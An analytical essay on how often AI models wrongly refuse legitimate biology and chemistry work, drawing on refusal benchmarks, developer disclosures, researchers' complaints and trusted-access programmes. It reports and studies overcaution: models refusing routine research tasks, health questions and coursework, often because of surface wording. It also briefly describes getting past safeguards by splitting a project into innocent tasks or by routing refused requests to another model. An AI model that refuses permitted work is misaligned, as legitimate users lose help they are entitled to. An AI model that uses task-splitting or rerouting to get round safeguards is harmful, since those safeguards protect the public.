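Most chatbots answer most harmless biology questions. SecureBio's *Measuring Biosecurity Safeguard Effectiveness with BioTIER* describes a test of 52 models with 542 questions written by experts. The experts thought models should refuse 249 of them to everyone, answer 149 only for verified researchers, and always answer the other 144. Many models answered every question in the last group, and the lowest score was 75%. Most of the wrongful refusals were on questions close to a dangerous subject.

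Refusal rates were much higher for professional work in a test by LatchBio, which makes software for biologists. The test, described in *Benchmarking Refusals in Agentic Biology*, gave AI agents 61 routine tasks adapted from published research and 46 fictional tasks that concealed a hazard. The 16 combinations of model and software refused between 7% and 74% of the routine tasks and between 1% and 62% of the hazardous ones. Nearly all of them refused routine tasks at a higher rate than hazardous ones.

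That comparison makes the safeguards look a little worse than they are, because the experts deliberately kept obvious warning words out of the hazardous tasks, while the routine tasks were full of them. However, a real attacker would presumably avoid those words too. The two tests' results are also more consistent than they look, because SecureBio asked questions, many of which a student might ask, while LatchBio gave agents research to carry out. Students are therefore unlikely to get many refusals, but microbiologists may get them every day.

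*RefusalBench* (Weidener, Brkić and colleagues, 2026) tested 19 models on 47 sets of three requests for computer-based protein design. Within each set the task stayed the same, but the target was a harmless human protein, a protein from a fairly dangerous microbe, or one from a toxin or a microbe under strict controls. The models' refusal rates for the same 141 requests ranged from under 1% to about 95%.

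A model can refuse often and still be poorly calibrated. Weidener and colleagues score models by subtracting the share of harmless requests they refuse from the share of dual-use requests they refuse. A model that refuses everything or nothing scores zero. Grok 4.20 had the best score, 0.787, although six models refused more often overall. Claude Opus 4.7 scored 65% lower than earlier versions and refused no more of the dual-use requests, so its additional refusals must have been mainly of harmless ones.

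This score counts every refusal of a dual-use request as correct, which is questionable. The requests had a legitimate research purpose. For example, a protein that binds to a toxin could lead to an antidote. A separate set of 15 plainly harmful requests better tests whether a model refuses what it should. Eight models refused at least 95% of them, and three refused almost none.

Evidence on chemistry is scarcer and older. Weidener and colleagues cite Noever and McKee's *Forbidden Science* (2025), which put questions about controlled substances to four models. Claude 3.5 Sonnet refused 73% of them, and a Mistral model tried to answer them all. Claude may have been right to refuse some of the questions, so 73% is not its rate of wrongful refusals. These models are also long out of date.

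Developers publish little about their own errors. Anthropic launched Claude Fable 5 in June 2026 with almost all biology questions blocked, and accepted that this would frustrate legitimate users. In August it said that an update had cut blocked requests by about 85%. The share of questions still blocked depends on how many were blocked before the update. If the original safeguards blocked 60 of every 100 ordinary biology questions, the new ones block nine, and if they blocked 20, the new ones block three.

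A blocked request to Fable 5 went to Opus 5, a less capable model, so the user lost only the difference in quality between the two models' answers. That difference may be tiny for a question about a blood test, but it could be large for someone designing a drug. Anthropic admits that Fable 5 is not yet usable for professional biology research.

OpenAI seems to have made the opposite choice a year earlier. The Decoder reported that its executives told staff models shouldn't refuse too often, because refusals could block health researchers. The worry was reasonable, but employees kept finding problematic answers after GPT-5's release.

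Even very accurate safeguards will stop far more honest people than attackers, because honest people are so much more numerous. Suppose a million people ask about biology and a hundred of them mean harm. A filter that stops 95% of the harmful requests and 2% of the honest ones will stop 95 attackers and about 20,000 honest people. That may be justified to prevent an epidemic, but it is hard to justify for information about a common poison.

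### Complaints from researchers

Patrick Boyle of American Wetware, which worked with LatchBio on its test, wrote that his daily experience of using leading models for bioengineering in May 2026 was "one of frustration". The anonymous biologist who wrote for Cremieux in June complained that Fable 5's safeguards at release blocked questions about personal health and undergraduate coursework. The biologist also thought that a history of interest in biology alone could plausibly get every question refused.

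Other complaints come from countries with fewer resources. *When AI safety blocks vaccine research*, a 2026 post on the Effective Altruism Forum, is by a researcher who was answering the Nigerian government's call for Lassa fever vaccines. The researcher tried ChatGPT, Claude and DeepSeek as guides to an established design method, and asks whether a model could recognise good intentions. In *Censoring policies for Biology in the name of the 'Trusted Access'*, a user of OpenAI's forum describes more than a year of unpredictable refusals on routine tasks. The user argues that the restrictions fall hardest on scientists in Brazil and similar countries, where software, reagents and institutional support are already harder to get.

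These people chose to complain, so their accounts can't show how common the problem is. But they do reveal a loss that refusal rates don't measure. If a tool refuses one routine task in ten without warning, a scientist with a deadline may stop relying on it for the other nine.

### Ways of drawing the line

Developers can separate permitted from forbidden answers in several ways, and most combine them.

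| Line drawn by | What it permits | What it blocks |
|---|---|---|
| Topic | Everything outside a list of subjects | Every question on a listed subject, including how to clean up a spill |
| Level of detail | A general account of how something works | Specific instructions that someone could follow |
| Stage of the work | Background, detection, protection and treatment | Help with producing or spreading something dangerous |
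| Signs of intent | Answers for anyone who seems to have an ordinary reason | Requests that come with threats, stated plans or suspicious behaviour |
| Verified identity | Detailed help for people the company has checked | The same help for everyone else |

Refusing whole topics is quick to implement and hard to argue with, which is why Anthropic could release Fable 5 for other subjects while it worked on something more precise. It fails because not everything in a topic is dangerous. In practice, it may also amount to keyword matching. In LatchBio's test, models that refused routine tasks more often also refused hazardous ones more often, with a correlation of 0.91, and LatchBio concludes that both kinds of refusal were reactions to surface wording. An automatic filter blocked 40% of GPT-5.5's routine tasks before they reached the model, which refused only another 4%. Meanwhile, a hazard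 hidden in a data file could go unnoticed.

Level of detail is a better guide to what a text lets someone do. Weidener and colleagues included a request in their set of plainly harmful ones only if it asked for a procedure and not just an explanation. A chatbot that used this rule to decide what to refuse would still tell a journalist how a nerve agent affects the body, but it would fail laboratory safety staff, who need exact details to do their jobs. It could also help someone cause harm, because a trained person who is stuck may need only a general hint.

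Dividing requests by stage is useful because some stages have few legitimate participants. Hardly anyone outside defence, policing and arms control needs help with spreading a poison, so refusing that help affects few legitimate users. Legitimate and harmful production are much harder to separate, as live vaccines show, and a single laboratory step often doesn't reveal which kind of project it belongs to.

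Intent would be the ideal test if anyone could observe it. A person who announces a plan to kill makes their intent clear, but careful plotters keep their plans secret, and novelists say alarming things for innocent reasons. In September 2026 Anthropic described cases in which it had blocked researchers. Fox Business' *Anthropic says it blocked possible efforts to use AI for biological weapons* reports that one had asked for help with a grant proposal to make a mosquito-borne virus more transmissible and dangerous. Such work can help with vaccines. Common Dreams, a progressive news site, reports that Anthropic found no concrete instance of a scientist trying to use its models for a malicious purpose, and that it closed the accounts out of caution. Anthropic seems to have based its decision on how much harm the work could do, because it couldn't establish the researchers' intent.

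### Checking who is asking

Trusted-access programmes replace guesses about intent with checks on identity. OpenAI's *Request Trusted Access for Biology Research* is open to organisations that can prove who they are and describe work that fits their mission. Approved uses include clinical work, public health, biosafety, regulatory compliance and supervised education. OpenAI asks applicants to confirm that they have controls against misuse by staff and a named person who oversees access. They must report suspected misuse within 24 hours and pay OpenAI's costs if someone sues over a use that broke the terms.

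OpenAI also restricts GPT‑Rosalind, a specialised model it announced in *Introducing GPT‑Rosalind for life sciences research* (2026). At first the model was only for qualified business customers in the United States, but since 11 September 2026 eligible organisations anywhere can apply. A subscription alone doesn't give access, according to OpenAI's *GPT-Rosalind for life sciences research*. Anthropic is building a similar programme with the US government for its most capable models. It said in *Expanding support for scientists* (August 2026) that it had enrolled the first participants, but that other biologists and chemists would stay limited to its Opus models for now.

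This approach suits the case in the last row of the invented table, where skilled people gain a lot and few of them mean harm. OpenAI concedes in its *Life Science Research Special Access Program* that its standard safeguards "can create high friction for some researchers", and a vetted scientist can avoid some of it.

The programmes do much less for people without a suitable employer. A freelance journalist, an amateur naturalist or a worried parent has no institutional mission or staff oversight to describe. A small laboratory in Nigeria might qualify but lack the staff to complete the application. Someone handling an emergency can't wait for approval. The checks can also admit the wrong person. Aum's chief biologist had done doctoral work in virology and might have looked respectable to a reviewer. None of the companies seems to have published how many applicants it rejects or how often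 approved users misuse their access.

SecureBio's three groups of questions suggest a sensible approach in which the user's identity matters only for the middle group. A student can ask about ordinary biology without showing identification, and a professor can't get help with a weapon by showing credentials. The main difficulty is deciding which questions belong in the middle group.

### Theatre, and the sum of small answers

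Many users object that refusing to state a public fact is just for show. The refusal doesn't stop a dishonest person, who can find the fact in a school textbook, and it tells an honest person only that the company suspects them. The objection is right whenever the fact is one search away and the chatbot would add nothing to it. Open-weight models strengthen the objection, since even the most cautious one in SecureBio's test refused fewer than half of the dangerous questions.

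Critics sometimes say both that refusals do little to stop attackers, who could use a textbook instead, and that refusals hold back medicine. These complaints conflict when they concern the same answer and the same user, because a textbook that would serve an attacker just as well would also serve a medical student. Both can hold when people have different alternatives. A determined attacker may switch to an unprotected model, while a hospital may allow its staff to use only one approved product. In that case, the refusal hinders honest users more than the attacker.

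Jogalekar raised the opposite objection about chemistry, that judging each answer alone misses what the answers add up to. According to Tom's Guide's *Anthropic says it blocked researchers using Claude for possible bioweapon research*, someone can divide a large project into dozens of innocent-looking tasks. Each answer might be public and harmless, so a reviewer who checked them one at a time would approve them all.

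Companies can look at whole conversations or an account's history, which should catch some plots that aren't apparent from any single question. But a virologist's history also looks like a series of steps towards a virus, so this is likely to flag the people who most need the help, as the biologist writing for Cremieux feared.

Occasional refusals also add up for honest users. Even the most permissive system in LatchBio's test refused 7% of routine tasks. If a project had ten such tasks and the refusals were independent, the chance of at least one refusal would be about 52% (1 − 0.93¹⁰). But refusals probably cluster on certain subjects, so many projects would have none and some would have several. Weidener and colleagues point out that a single refusal can stop all the later steps in an automated project.

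A company also sees only the part of a project that reaches its own models. According to Fox Business, the researchers who wanted help with the grant proposal were using an outside platform that automatically sent rejected requests to another company's model. If that model answered, the refusal delayed them by a few seconds, while an honest scientist who accepted the first refusal would have lost more.
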